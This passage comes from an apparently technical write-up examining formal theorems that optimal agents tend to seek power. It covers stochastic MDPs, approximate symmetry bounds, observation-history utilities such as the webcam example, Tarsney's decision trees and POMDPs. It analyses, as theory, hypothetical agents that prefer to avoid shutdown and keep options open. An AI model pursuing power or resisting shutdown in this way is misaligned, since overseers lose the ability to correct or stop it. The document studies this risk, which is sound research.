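The conclusion can fail when the copy is missing, as a small environment shows. From the start, going left always leads to x₁, and going right leads to a room with two levers. The upper lever sends the agent to x₂ or x₃ with equal probability, and the lower lever sends it to x₄ or x₅ with equal probability. States x₁ through x₅ are terminal, and the agent cares only about the long run.

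Under uniform IID reward, going right offers more options and more POWER than going left, and is optimal about 62% of the time. POWER is 1/2 on the left. In the room with the levers, it is the expected value of the better of two lotteries, each worth the mean of two uniform draws, which comes to 37/60, or about 0.62. The probability that going right is optimal is also 37/60, because the reward of x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and so falls below the value of the better lottery with that probability.

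That is much less than a count of end states would suggest. Four of the five end states are on the right, and if the agent could choose among them, right would be optimal for 4/5 of reward functions. With a single lever that led to each of the four with equal probability, right would have POWER 1/2 and be optimal half the time, like left, because the agent could not choose which of the four it reached.

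In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that an agent choosing a final screen in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge will usually leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. The game is deterministic, and they remark that in a stochastic setting the analysis "would proceed similarly", with the agent choosing among probability distributions over screens. The framework carries over, but one would have to count these distributions instead of screens, and check that they match.

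The rewards 10, 9, 7, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the five terminal states in 120 ways. Left is optimal when the reward of x₁ is higher than the average reward of each pair. For each choice of x₁'s reward, the other four rewards can form two pairs in three ways, each of which accounts for 8 of the assignments.

| Reward of x₁ | Pairings in which left is optimal | Permutations in which left is optimal |
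|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 of 3 | 24 |
| 9 | 3 of 3 | 24 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 16 |
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| Total | | 64 of 120 |

When x₁ has reward 7, right is better only if 10 and 9 are paired. In the other two pairings, the 10 and the 9 are each paired with a 1 or a 0, so neither lottery averages more than 5.5. There are no ties, so right is optimal in the remaining 56 permutations. The claim that right is optimal for most reward functions is false here, even though it is optimal for most draws of uniform IID reward. The corresponding claim about POWER is also false, because for a single known reward function, POWER at γ = 1 is the value of the best option.

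The orbit in the 2021 theorems also includes arrangements that move these rewards onto the start and the lever room. The failure remains when those arrangements are included. With the seven rewards 63, 62, 60, 56, 48, 32 and 0 spread over all seven states, left is optimal in 2,688 of the 5,040 permutations, the same fraction of 8/15.

One bad outcome greatly lowers a gamble's average reward. With the rewards 10, 9, 7, 1 and 0, three outcomes are good and two are bad, so a gamble is likely to include a bad one, while the sure outcome is usually good. The gambles do better when good outcomes are rarer. With the rewards 10, 9, 3, 1 and 0, going right, which leads to the gambles, is optimal in 72 of the 120 permutations. Drawing IID rewards is equivalent to picking a list of values and then arranging it at random, so the 62% figure is an average over many orbits, and the figure for some orbits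 can still be below one half.

A claim that holds for most reward functions also holds for every IID distribution, but the gambles show that a claim can hold for one IID distribution without holding for most reward functions. The shape of the IID distribution also matters in the gambles. If each reward is 1 − u²⁰, where u is uniform between 0 and 1, most rewards are close to 1 and a few are far lower. Left is then optimal with probability at least 0.51, although right still has more POWER.

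Neither direction is optimal for most reward functions, so the theorems' notion of "most" does not rank them. The decision trees in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also leave some options unranked, and the paper argues that instrumental convergence is more predictive where agents can gain absolute or near-absolute power. In an MDP, the extreme case is a state from which the agent can move to any state in one step with certainty and stay there. Turner and colleagues prove that no state has more POWER than this one. An agent in this position can always get its best state with certainty, and no lottery is worth more than that, so its preference for the position does not depend on a symmetry.

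The gambles also fail to meet the more general criterion of Turner and Tadepalli, which requires one permutation that turns every parameter setting under which the agent picks the smaller set into one under which it picks the larger set. If such a permutation existed here, right would be optimal at least as often as left in every orbit, but left is optimal in 64 cases and right in only 56.

### Seeking POWER by risking shutdown

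In the deterministic examples so far, actions that keep options open have usually also avoided dead ends. When transitions are random, an action can do one without the other, because the 2021 definition scores it by the average POWER of the states it might lead to.

In one example, an agent chooses between a safe action that leads to a room with two places to settle and a risky action that leads with equal probability to a dead end or a room with nine places to settle. Under uniform IID reward and γ = 1, the safe action leads to POWER 2/3, while the risky action leads to an average of 0.7 (0.9 in the large room and 0.5 in the dead end). The risky action therefore counts as seeking POWER by definition, even though it has a 1/2 chance of permanently shutting the agent down. It is also optimal for about 51% of reward functions.

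This is consistent with the theorems, which imply nothing about this pair of actions. But in a stochastic environment, showing that an agent seeks POWER does not by itself show that it avoids shutdown.

### Small risks

The problem caused by a 50/50 gamble disappears under uniform IID reward when the chance element is small, but the claim about most reward functions is more fragile.

Chance can be added to the four-state graph with a pit, which is another terminal state. Going right now leads to the hall with probability 0.9 and to the pit with probability 0.1. From the hall, the agent can still stay or go on to the garden. At γ near 1, the share of uniform IID reward functions for which right is optimal changes smoothly with the probability of the pit, from 66.7% with no pit to 66.5% at a probability of 1% and 65% at 10%.

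The rewards 1111, 1110, 1100, 1000 and 0 can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. Left is optimal in 40 of them without the pit risk and in 70 with the 10% risk. The rewards are spaced so that a 10% chance of a worse reward in the pit outweighs the gain from a slightly better hall or garden. If the risk is 1% or one in a million, more unevenly spaced rewards give the same 70. However small the risk, some orbit reverses the conclusion, so no theorem can allow slightly different lotteries and still make the same claim about every orbit.

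A weaker claim still holds. Under IID reward, the probability that right is optimal is an average over orbits. So if that probability is 1 − δ, left can be optimal for half or more of the members in at most a fraction 2δ of the orbits, weighted by how likely the distribution is to produce them. Suppose the right side has 98 places to settle and a 1% risk of the pit. Under uniform IID reward, right is optimal 98.5% of the time, so left can be optimal for half or more of the members in at most 3% of orbits. With only the hall, the garden and a 10% risk, the bound rises to 70%, which is too weak to be useful.

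This repairs the claim when one side is overwhelmingly larger, but the result again depends on a particular distribution over rewards, which the 2021 version avoided by using orbits.

### A bound for approximate copies

The swap argument itself can be adapted to lotteries that nearly match. Nobody appears to have published this version, but the derivation is elementary.

The relevant distance is total variation, which *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines as half the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between the probabilities two lotteries assign. It is 0 when the lotteries are identical and 1 when they share no outcome. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, two lotteries at distance η differ in average reward by at most η, whatever the reward function. Any bounded rewards can be rescaled to lie in that range, and the same rescaling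 works for the whole orbit.

Suppose that, after the swap φ, every option in D′ is within η of some option in D. Write $V_D(r)$ for the highest average reward available in D under r. Under the swapped reward function φr, the option in D that nearly copies the best option in D′ is worth almost as much as that option was before:

$$V_D(\varphi r)\ \ge\ V_{D'}(r)-\eta.$$

Each option in D′ is worth under φr what its swapped version is worth under r, and the swapped version is within η of something in D:

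$$V_{D'}(\varphi r)\ \le\ V_D(r)+\eta.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$V_D(\varphi r)-V_{D'}(\varphi r)\ \ge\ V_{D'}(r)-V_D(r)-2\eta.$$

So if r favours D′ by more than 2η, φr favours D. Because different reward functions have different partners, every orbit has at least as many members that favour D as members that favour D′ by more than 2η. With η = 0, this is the original comparison between the two sets. If the agent has other options that the swap doesn't change, D′ must also beat those by more than η, so that D still beats them after the swap.

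In the pit example, swapping the dead end with the hall turns the left-hand option into the hall for certain, which is 0.1 away from "hall with probability 0.9, pit with probability 0.1". Any reward function that favours left by more than 0.2 therefore has a partner that favours right. This is consistent with the reversal in 70 of 120 permutations, because enough of those 70 are near-ties when rewards are rescaled to between 0 and 1.

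The threshold is close to the best possible. If the dead end has reward 1, the hall 0.9, and the garden and pit 0, then left is worth 1 and right 0.81, a margin of 0.19. After the dead end and the hall swap rewards, both sides are worth 0.9, so right only ties with left.

The bound weakens as near-ties become more common. Under uniform IID reward with the 10% pit, left is better by more than 0.2 for about 17% of reward functions and by less than that for about 18%. Leaving out these near-ties, right must be optimal for at least half of the remaining 82%, so the bound guarantees that it is optimal for at least 41% of reward functions. The true figure is 65%. Much of the gap arises because the argument uses the copy in the hall but not the one in the garden.

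For the sure outcome against two gambles, the bound applies to no reward function. No swap can bring a sure outcome closer than 1/2 to a 50/50 lottery, so the threshold 2η is at least 1, and a reward function with values between 0 and 1 cannot favour left by more than 1.

### Small risks add up for far-sighted agents

Of the 2021 results, the theorem about lasting options applies most widely in deterministic environments, because it considers only an agent's long-run behavior and ignores how the agent gets there. In stochastic environments, this focus on the long run makes the theorem very sensitive to small risks.

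If the agent in the four-state graph without the pit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into the dead end at every step in the hall or the garden, it will eventually fall in, whatever its policy. In the long run, every policy spends all its time in the dead end, so there is only one RSD, every policy has the same average reward, and POWER at γ = 1 is 1/2 in every state. Theorem 6.13 then gives no reason to go right, although the transition probabilities have hardly changed.

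The size of the disturbance depends on the discount rate. An agent that tries to stay in the hall spends the following share of its discounted time in the dead end.

| γ | Share of discounted time in the dead end |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 1 |

These shares are also the total variation distances between staying in the hall with and without the fault. The bound for approximate copies works at any γ below 1 if the modeller multiplies the visit distributions by 1 − γ so that each sums to 1. The fault barely affects the bound at γ = 0.9, but the bound is already useless at γ = 0.999.

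In this case, however, the problem has an exact workaround. Going left puts the agent in the dead end at once, so going right makes a difference only until the agent falls. The probability that it is still up shrinks by a factor of 0.999 per step, just as the weight of later reward shrinks by a factor of γ. Comparing the two actions is therefore the same as comparing them in the fault-free graph with a discount rate of 0.999γ. The result for every discount rate applies to that graph, so for most reward functions right is optimal at every γ below 1. Under uniform IID reward and γ = 0.99, right is optimal for 66.5% of reward functions, almost the same as without the fault.

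A constant risk of breakdown works like a shorter planning horizon. This holds only if the risk is the same everywhere on the right-hand side. If the garden were twice as dangerous as the hall, no single discount rate could replace the risk of breakdown, and the environment would again have irregular chance.

### What remains open about "almost similar" sets

Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets of RSDs as a subject for future work, along with partial observability and suboptimal policies. The examples above show that a theorem covering every orbit and every reward function cannot allow even a small mismatch, so an approximate theorem must cover less. It could exclude near-ties, as the bound does, or hold for most orbits instead of all. Nobody has worked out which restriction weakens the theorem least in environments that people care about.

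The closest published work uses distances between whole MDPs. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts from a case in which an agent does not seek power and examines whether that remains true in similar MDPs. For near-optimal policies, it measures similarity with a distance of the kind Ferns developed, which compares the rewards of two states, their transition probabilities and, recursively, the states they lead to. Its claim is about a particular agent, whereas the power-seeking theorems need an approximate symmetry theorem that would compare two sets of options across a whole range of goals.

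Such a distance is also hard to use in the swap argument because it depends on the rewards, which the argument rearranges. Two states that are close under r can be far apart under φr. Total variation avoids this by ignoring rewards, but it treats any two distinct states as completely different, however alike they are. An intermediate distance might allow larger mismatches if the theorem covered only goals that give similar rewards to similar states. But the theorem would then exclude most of the orbit. The same difficulty arose earlier with Turner's defence against the action log.

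Turner and Tadepalli prove that if the larger set contains n exact copies of the smaller one, and the corresponding swaps leave the agent's full set of options unchanged, the larger set is chosen at least n times as often as the smaller one in every orbit, ties aside. An approximate version would help most in realistic cases, where one side might offer thousands of options that nearly match a single option on the other. It would require a proof that the partners produced by different approximate copies are still distinct, and no such proof exists for the general case.

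No one has measured η in a large environment. In the examples here, η follows from a few probabilities, but in a game or a robot simulator, one would have to compute the available lotteries and then search for the swap that matches them best. The number of possible swaps grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Without an estimate of η, one cannot tell whether a mismatch leaves the conclusion intact or reverses it.

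## Replacing states with outcomes and observation histories

The swap argument needed only two sets of lotteries, a number for each outcome, and the fact that swapping outcomes in both the lotteries and the numbers just reorders a sum. It didn't use the way an agent moves from state to state. Turner had expected that extending the theorems beyond MDPs would be very hard. A year later, he and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, worked out the basics in half an hour, and Turner concluded that the theorems had never really been about MDPs.

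### Choosing the best of finitely many vectors

Let d be the number of outcomes that a goal could distinguish. Turner and Tadepalli allow an outcome to be a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of a physical item. An outcome lottery x is a vector of d probabilities that sum to 1, and a utility function u is a vector of d numbers giving the worth of each outcome. The expected utility of the lottery is x · u. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the lottery with the highest x · u from the finite set C of lotteries that it can bring about. The theorems compare how often the agent's choice falls in each of two subsets of C.

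The MDP results fit this description. For average reward the vectors are RSDs, for lower discount rates they are visit distributions, and the reward function takes the place of u. The MDP matters only because it determines which vectors belong to C. Any other model that yields a finite set of lotteries would also work, even if the next observation depends on the whole history or the rules change halfway through.

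Theorem A.13 of Turner and Tadepalli states the result at this level. It covers every decision rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. Write p(X | u) for the probability that an agent with utility function u picks a lottery in X from the full set C. Suppose that B contains n copies of A, which means that there are n swaps, each of which turns A into a part of B and leaves the parts made by the other swaps as they were. Suppose also that each swap maps C onto itself. Then, in every orbit of utility functions,

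$$\#\{u: p(B\mid u)>p(A\mid u)\}\ \ge\ n\cdot\#\{u: p(B\mid u)<p(A\mid u)\}.$$

For at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit, therefore, the agent is at least as likely to choose from B as from A.

To see why, suppose that u makes the agent more likely to choose from A than from B. Applying one of the swaps to both the lotteries and the utilities leaves every expected utility and C unchanged. The swapped utility function therefore exchanges the agent's probabilities of picking from A and from its copy in B, so it favours B. Each u that favours A has n partners of this kind, one for each swap. Two utility functions can't share a partner through different swaps, because each would then have to give A a higher probability than the other does.

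The agent no longer has to be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a Pac-Man position that has three outcomes (a ghost, an apple and a cherry), to which they assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in all six possible ways. Agents that maximise or minimise utility each avoid the ghost in four of the six cases. A Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, is more likely to avoid the ghost than not in four cases. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is more likely to avoid the ghost in only two cases, and equally likely to avoid it or not in the other four. The theorem still holds for the satisficer, but only because it allows ties.

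The theorem doesn't cover rules that ignore expected utility, such as always choosing the ghost. Learning algorithms need a separate argument, because a learner may never discover some of its options.

### The webcam

Outcomes can be something other than states, such as observation histories, which are the full sequences of observations an agent receives. In Turner's setting, the agent takes one of finitely many actions at each step, up to a fixed last step. After each action it receives one of finitely many observations, whose probabilities may depend on all earlier actions and observations. A utility function assigns a number to each complete observation history.

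In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what the webcam shows. In a version with four pixels and five steps, flipping pixel 1 first leaves the agent with one possible observation history. If it flips pixel 2 first, it has four more flips with four choices each. Every sequence of flips produces a different sequence of images, so 4⁴ = 256 histories remain.

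The death history can swap places with any of those 256, so the options after pixel 2 contain 256 copies of the single option after pixel 1. For every utility function, at least 256/257 of its permutations make flipping pixel 2 at least as good as flipping pixel 1. With k further flips instead of four, this lower bound is 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1). Flipping pixel 3 or 4 first also leaves 256 histories in each case, so if no two histories have the same utility, flipping pixel 1 is the best first move in only 1 of every 769 permutations.

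In some orbits, many of the cases counted as "at least as good" are ties. With sixteen possible images at each of five steps, there are 1,048,576 conceivable histories, and the agent can bring about only 769 of them. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to a single history and 0 to the rest. In all but 769 members of its orbit, the agent cannot bring about the history with utility 1, so every move is equally good. In the remaining members, that history is a surviving history 768 times and the death history once.

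Turner's own version has 10,000 pixels and 50 steps, so an agent that survives has 10¹⁹⁶ possible histories. He says that two atoms picked at random from the universe are about 10¹¹⁷ times more likely to be the same atom than a utility function is to favour dying. This assumes a uniform distribution over utility functions. The number is so large because a function drawn from that distribution can give very different values to two histories that differ in a single pixel of a single frame.

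The theorem also covers losses of control short of death. If flipping pixel 1 restricted the agent to the first two pixels from then on, 2⁴ = 16 histories would remain. The 256 histories after flipping pixel 2 contain 16 separate copies of that set, so flipping pixel 2 would still be at least as good as flipping pixel 1 under at least 16/17 of permutations.

Computer chess has a related phenomenon called the Beal effect. A chess program normally looks some number of moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there. Even if the scores are random, a program that looks further ahead consistently beats one that looks less far. It tends to choose positions with more available moves, because a larger set of random numbers usually has a higher maximum, and having many moves available is an advantage in chess. The theorems don't cover this case, since chess has an opponent, but the effect occurs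 for the same reason.

### Sixteen end states or eight

A reward function over states is far more restricted than a utility function over histories. Turner also models the four-pixel environment as an MDP whose state records the image, the time and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays in its last state forever, so only that state matters for average reward. Dying leads to one final state. Turner counts 16 final states for survivors, one for each pattern of four pixels, and concludes that only 16/17 of permuted reward functions favour surviving the first step.

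This count is too high. The agent has to flip exactly one pixel at each step, so the number of lit pixels alternates between even and odd, and only half of the 16 patterns are possible after a fixed number of flips. If the image starts blank in the five-step version, survivors end with one or three lit pixels, which makes 8 patterns, so the correct fraction is 8/9. Turner's figure would be right if the agent could also leave the image alone for a step. The correction strengthens his point that the tendency is much weaker for rewards over states. The gap also widens with time, since after 49 further flips a survivor could have produced about 3 × 10²⁹ histories but still has only 8 possible final states.

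Both fractions describe the same environment. An agent that cares only about the final image values all histories that end in the same image equally. The 256 histories after pixel 2 fall into eight groups by final image, with 24 to 40 histories in each. Permuting utilities over histories breaks up these groups, as it did for goals that ignore the action log.

In an MDP, states determine what can happen next, and goals assign value to those same states. The general theorem separates these two roles, so a modeller has to choose the list of outcomes independently of the dynamics.

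Rohin Shah suggested that the conclusion would hold even if simple utility functions were more probable than complicated ones. He argued that for every goal that favours dying, there are n goals that favour survival and are only slightly more complicated. He withdrew the argument when a commenter pointed out that specifying one of n permutations takes log₂ n bits, and that each extra bit halves a goal's probability. In the four-pixel example, each of the 256 partners needs 8 extra bits, so by this count they are together at most as probable as the one goal that favours dying.

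### Goals that also depend on actions

The tendency vanishes if utility can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. The four-pixel environment has 4⁵ = 1,024 action-observation histories, 256 for each first move, because a dead agent's choices still distinguish histories. Swapping the 256 that begin with flipping pixel 1, which kills the agent, for the 256 that begin with flipping pixel 2 turns any utility function that favours one move into one that favours the other. Every orbit therefore has exactly as many members that favour dying as favour flipping pixel 2.

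| What goals can depend on | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share that favour pixel 2 over pixel 1, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The observation history | 1 | 256 | 256/257 |
| Actions and observations | 256 | 256 | 1/2 |

This is the action log again, and the new formulation makes it easier to see where the effect comes from. Every first move leaves the agent with the same number of action sequences, but those sequences produce 256 distinct outcomes if the agent is alive and only one if it is dead. A log gives each sequence its own outcome, so dying no longer reduces the agent's influence over outcomes. Time-reversible dynamics can act as a log, as ofer argued, but Turner notes that reversibility is not enough if the agent sees only part of the world.

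### What the general version still requires

The horizon and the sets of actions and observations must all be finite. Turner defends this by arguing that a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes, though he suspects the assumption is unnecessary. Infinite sets bring their own difficulties. The agent no longer needs to see the state, but it must know how probable each history is under each plan. The environment still contains no other decision-maker.

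If observations are deterministic, every plan leads to one certain history, so the symmetry condition holds automatically and only the number of histories matters. If observations are random, the lotteries over histories have to match exactly, as they did for MDPs. A commenter on Turner's argument proposed a case in which flipping pixel 1 turns on an orange or purple light at random, while flipping pixel 2 turns on a red, green or blue one at random. No permutation turns an even lottery over two outcomes into an even lottery over three. Turner agreed that the theorems do not apply to this case, and said that a theorem for every pair of sets would prove far too much.

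His remark is easy to confirm if the light is the only outcome that matters. If a utility function gives 1 to one colour and 0 to the other four, pixel 2 is better in three fifths of the permutations. If it gives 0 to one colour and 1 to the other four, pixel 1 is better in three fifths of them.

As in MDPs, the result still holds under randomness that affects every plan in the same way. For example, the 256/257 figure would not change if the last image always had either an orange or a purple tint, with equal probability.

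Theorem A.13 covers only part of what Turner and colleagues proved for MDPs, because it concerns what the agent chooses, not POWER. Turner and Tadepalli call choosing the larger set power-seeking because it keeps more options open. Turner expects money and social influence to eventually turn out to be forms of power in this formal sense, but acknowledges that the theorems do not directly show that acquiring them is useful for most goals.

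The generalisation does not answer Thorstad's objection to the 2021 framework, which he calls the Orbital Markov Model. He notes that most later theorems build on this framework. Theorem A.13 drops the Markov part but keeps the orbits, the part he objects to. He also distinguishes the claim that agents will pursue power from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to a degree catastrophic for humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The webcam result has no bearing on the stronger claim, because it compares two first moves and implies nothing about how much an agent would sacrifice to stay alive.

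Turner has also become sceptical of his argument about observation histories. In 2023 he described it as correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals. Theorem A.13 addresses his first objection, since it covers many agents that are not optimal, but it still describes each agent by a utility function over outcomes.

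### Decision trees without states

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney does not start from states. He objects that the earlier theorems make specific assumptions about the situations an agent faces and about its goals, in particular that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards. The objection about goals applies better to the 2021 results than to Theorem A.13, which allows any utility function over outcomes.

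In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies in advance how the agent will make every choice, possibly at random, and so produces a lottery, or probability distribution, over outcomes. If the agent maximises expected utility, a position in the tree matters only for the set of lotteries the agent can still bring about from there.

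Tarsney gives the agent a random utility function instead of counting members of an orbit. Its distribution must make all permutations of a utility function equally likely, rule out no utility function, and give probability zero to indifference between all outcomes. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if, under every such distribution, an agent offered two positions is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose that one, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to. A claim that holds for most members of every orbit is weakly convergent, because these distributions give all members of an orbit equal weight.

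He then defines four senses in which position X can give an agent more power than position Y.

| X gives more power than Y if | Convergence, according to Tarsney |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | Strict |
| Y's lotteries lie in the interior of X's, so X extends them in every direction | Absolute |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others, once the outcomes are permuted | Weak |
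| Y's lotteries lie in the interior of X's once the outcomes are permuted | Strict |

Where the second sense applies, any such agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach X. But Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely satisfy either of the first two senses, since most actions close off something that another action leaves open. Survival fits the first sense if a living agent could obtain the dead agent's lottery by doing nothing. In the webcam example, the living agent could not do this because the first image already differs, so that comparison needs a permutation.

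Tarsney uses a small decision tree to show why the third sense guarantees so little. Going up gives three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones and leaves the second as an extra option, so going down gives more power. But the agent goes up whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down whenever it prefers the second to the first. The two preferences are equally likely, and the extra lottery never changes whether the agent goes up or down.

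Tarsney allows any permutation in the last two senses of power, whereas the MDP theorems and Theorem A.13 allow only swaps in pairs. This restriction is necessary. Compare the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) with its rotation (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), which has the same power in the third sense. If an agent values exactly one of the three outcomes, and each is equally likely to be that one, it prefers the rotated lottery in two cases out of three. If it dislikes exactly one, it prefers the original in two cases out of three. Neither lottery is at least as likely to be chosen in both situations, so weak convergence fails. The proof of the fourth result relies on the third, so it has the same gap. Both proofs work if the permutation only swaps outcomes in pairs, because repeating a swap undoes it and each utility function then has a partner with the opposite preference.

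Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking can cover every pair of positions, using an example that works for three or more outcomes. With five outcomes, suppose one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other four with probability 1/4 each. A second position lets the agent raise one outcome to probability 3/7, leaving the others with 1/7 each.

| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
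|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other four | 1 | 6/7 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other four | 1/4 | 3/7 |

Tarsney calls the first agent easy to please, since it mainly wants protection against the worst outcome, and the second hard to please, since it wants a better chance of the best. Complete ignorance about which outcome is which is compatible with both kinds of utility function, so whichever position a ranking puts first, some distribution of utilities makes the agent more likely to choose the other. The two kinds of agent also choose differently in the coloured lights example. Predicting the choice requires knowing how an agent's utilities tend to be distributed, which a model of the environment does not include.

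How much this matters depends on the choices AI agents will face. Tarsney expects convergence to predict relatively little in a world of many strong actors, much like today's, where pursuing power is risky and usually rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

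## Agents that cannot see the whole state

In the webcam example, the agent's goal concerned the images it saw, but most goals people would give a machine concern the world itself. The owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean floor, not just a camera feed that shows one. To describe such a goal for an agent with limited senses, a model needs both hidden states and observations.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, plus a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the action and resulting state. Rewards still depend on the state, but after each action the agent receives only an observation. Parr (2024), in *Partially Observable MDPs (POMDPs)*, gives the example of an air-defence operator who tracks an unidentified target and has to wait or shoot. The state includes whether the target is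 hostile, but the operator has to act on a probability.

Treating the latest observation as the state, an idea Parr calls a straw man, would not give an MDP to which the theorems could apply. Two states that look alike would count as one, and what comes next would depend on more than the present observation.

### Beliefs as states

A belief state is the agent's probability distribution over hidden states, given everything it has done and observed. Write b(s) for the probability the agent gives to state s. After it takes action a and observes z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

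$$b'(s')=\frac{P(z\mid s',a)\,\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(z\mid b,a)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it corrects that prediction by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The MIT course notes *From HMMs to POMDPs to Bandits* also describe the update as prediction followed by correction.

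The standard example is the tiger problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening is unreliable. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and begins with a belief of 1/2 for each door. It then hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so only the correction changes the belief. The left door gets 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the right door 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the belief rises to 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

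The probability of each possible next belief depends only on the current belief and action. For example, from a belief of 0.85, listening leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and to 0.5 with probability 0.255. Every POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward of a belief is the average reward of the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities, and a policy that is optimal in this belief MDP is optimal in the POMDP.

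### Why the theorems do not apply to the belief MDP

The 2021 theorems require a finite number of states, so they don't cover every partially observed problem, although such a problem can be recast as a belief MDP. Even two hidden states can give rise to infinitely many beliefs. In the tiger problem, the agent's belief depends on how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other, and each extra report on that side moves the belief closer to 0 or 1 without ever reaching either.

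A time limit removes this problem. An agent that can listen at most ten times has only 21 possible beliefs about the tiger. The more serious problem is that the theorems permute rewards over states, and in a belief MDP the states are beliefs.

If there are two hidden states, with reward 0 in one and 1 in the other, an agent certain of the first has expected reward 0, an agent certain of the second has 1, and an evenly divided agent has 0.5. These three rewards can be assigned to the three beliefs in six ways, but only the two that give 0.5 to the undecided belief could come from rewards on the hidden states. Two of the others give the undecided belief the highest reward, so an agent with such a goal would value its own ignorance whatever the hidden state. An orbit over beliefs consists largely of goals like this, just as an orbit over action logs consists largely of goals that reward particular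 sequences of actions.

### Counting visits to hidden states

The way round is to leave the rewards on the hidden states and count visits to those. The agent does not know which state it is in, but given its initial belief and its plan, the expected discounted time in each hidden state is still a definite number. The formula for a visit distribution carries over unchanged, except that the policy π now chooses each action from the history of earlier actions and observations, and the expectation also runs over the initial belief b and the observations. A policy's value is again the product of two vectors:

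$$V^{\pi}_r(b,\gamma)=f^{\pi,b}(\gamma)\cdot r.$$

Each vector has one entry per hidden state, however many beliefs the agent might pass through.

If the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, the number of plans is finite too. A plan specifies an action for each sequence of observations the agent might have received so far. With two actions and two observations, there are 128 plans for three steps, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Searching that many plans is hard, but the theorems only need the number to be finite.

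If some swap φ of hidden states turns every visit vector available after a first action a′ into one available after another first action a, then the swap argument for MDPs works as before, and a is at least as good as a′ for most reward functions. Averaging the same argument over a distribution of reward functions shows that a belief with the larger set of visit vectors has at least as much POWER for most distributions, if POWER for a belief is defined as the normalised average of the best value attainable from it.

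The theorems' reasoning extends to finite POMDPs with a time limit, but applying it still requires checking whether the vectors match. A match is harder to find than in an MDP because the vectors also depend on observation probabilities.

### A blind agent

An unpublished working note applies Theorem A.13, which then existed only in a draft by Turner, to a POMDP with nine states, two actions and one possible observation. The agent is blind because it always receives the same observation. It can plan but never learns how its plan is going. Six states are terminal, and the transitions below are one simple way to connect all nine.

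From the start, going left leads to room s₁ and going right leads to room s₂. In s₁, going left takes the agent to x₁ with probability 0.7 or y₁ with probability 0.3, and going right takes it to x₂ or y₂ with the same probabilities. In s₂, both actions take it to x₃ with probability 0.7 or y₃ with probability 0.3.

No observation ever corrects the agent's beliefs. The agent begins certain that it is at the start, and after going left it is certain that it is in s₁. After going left again, it has a belief of 0.7 for x₁ and 0.3 for y₁, which it keeps forever. It can reach only six beliefs (the start, the two rooms and three lotteries over terminal states). Because the agent never finds out which terminal state it reached, each action leads to a single next belief, so the belief MDP is deterministic even though the POMDP is not.

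At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted visits to the hidden states are as follows.

| Plan | Start | s₁ | s₂ | x₁ | y₁ | x₂ | y₂ | x₃ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 5.67 | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, then right | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.67 | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then either | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.67 | 2.43 |

Swapping s₁ with s₂, x₁ with x₃ and y₁ with y₃ turns the last row into the first. The options on the left therefore include a copy of the option on the right, plus one more, so going left is at least as good as going right for most reward functions. The same swap works at every discount rate.

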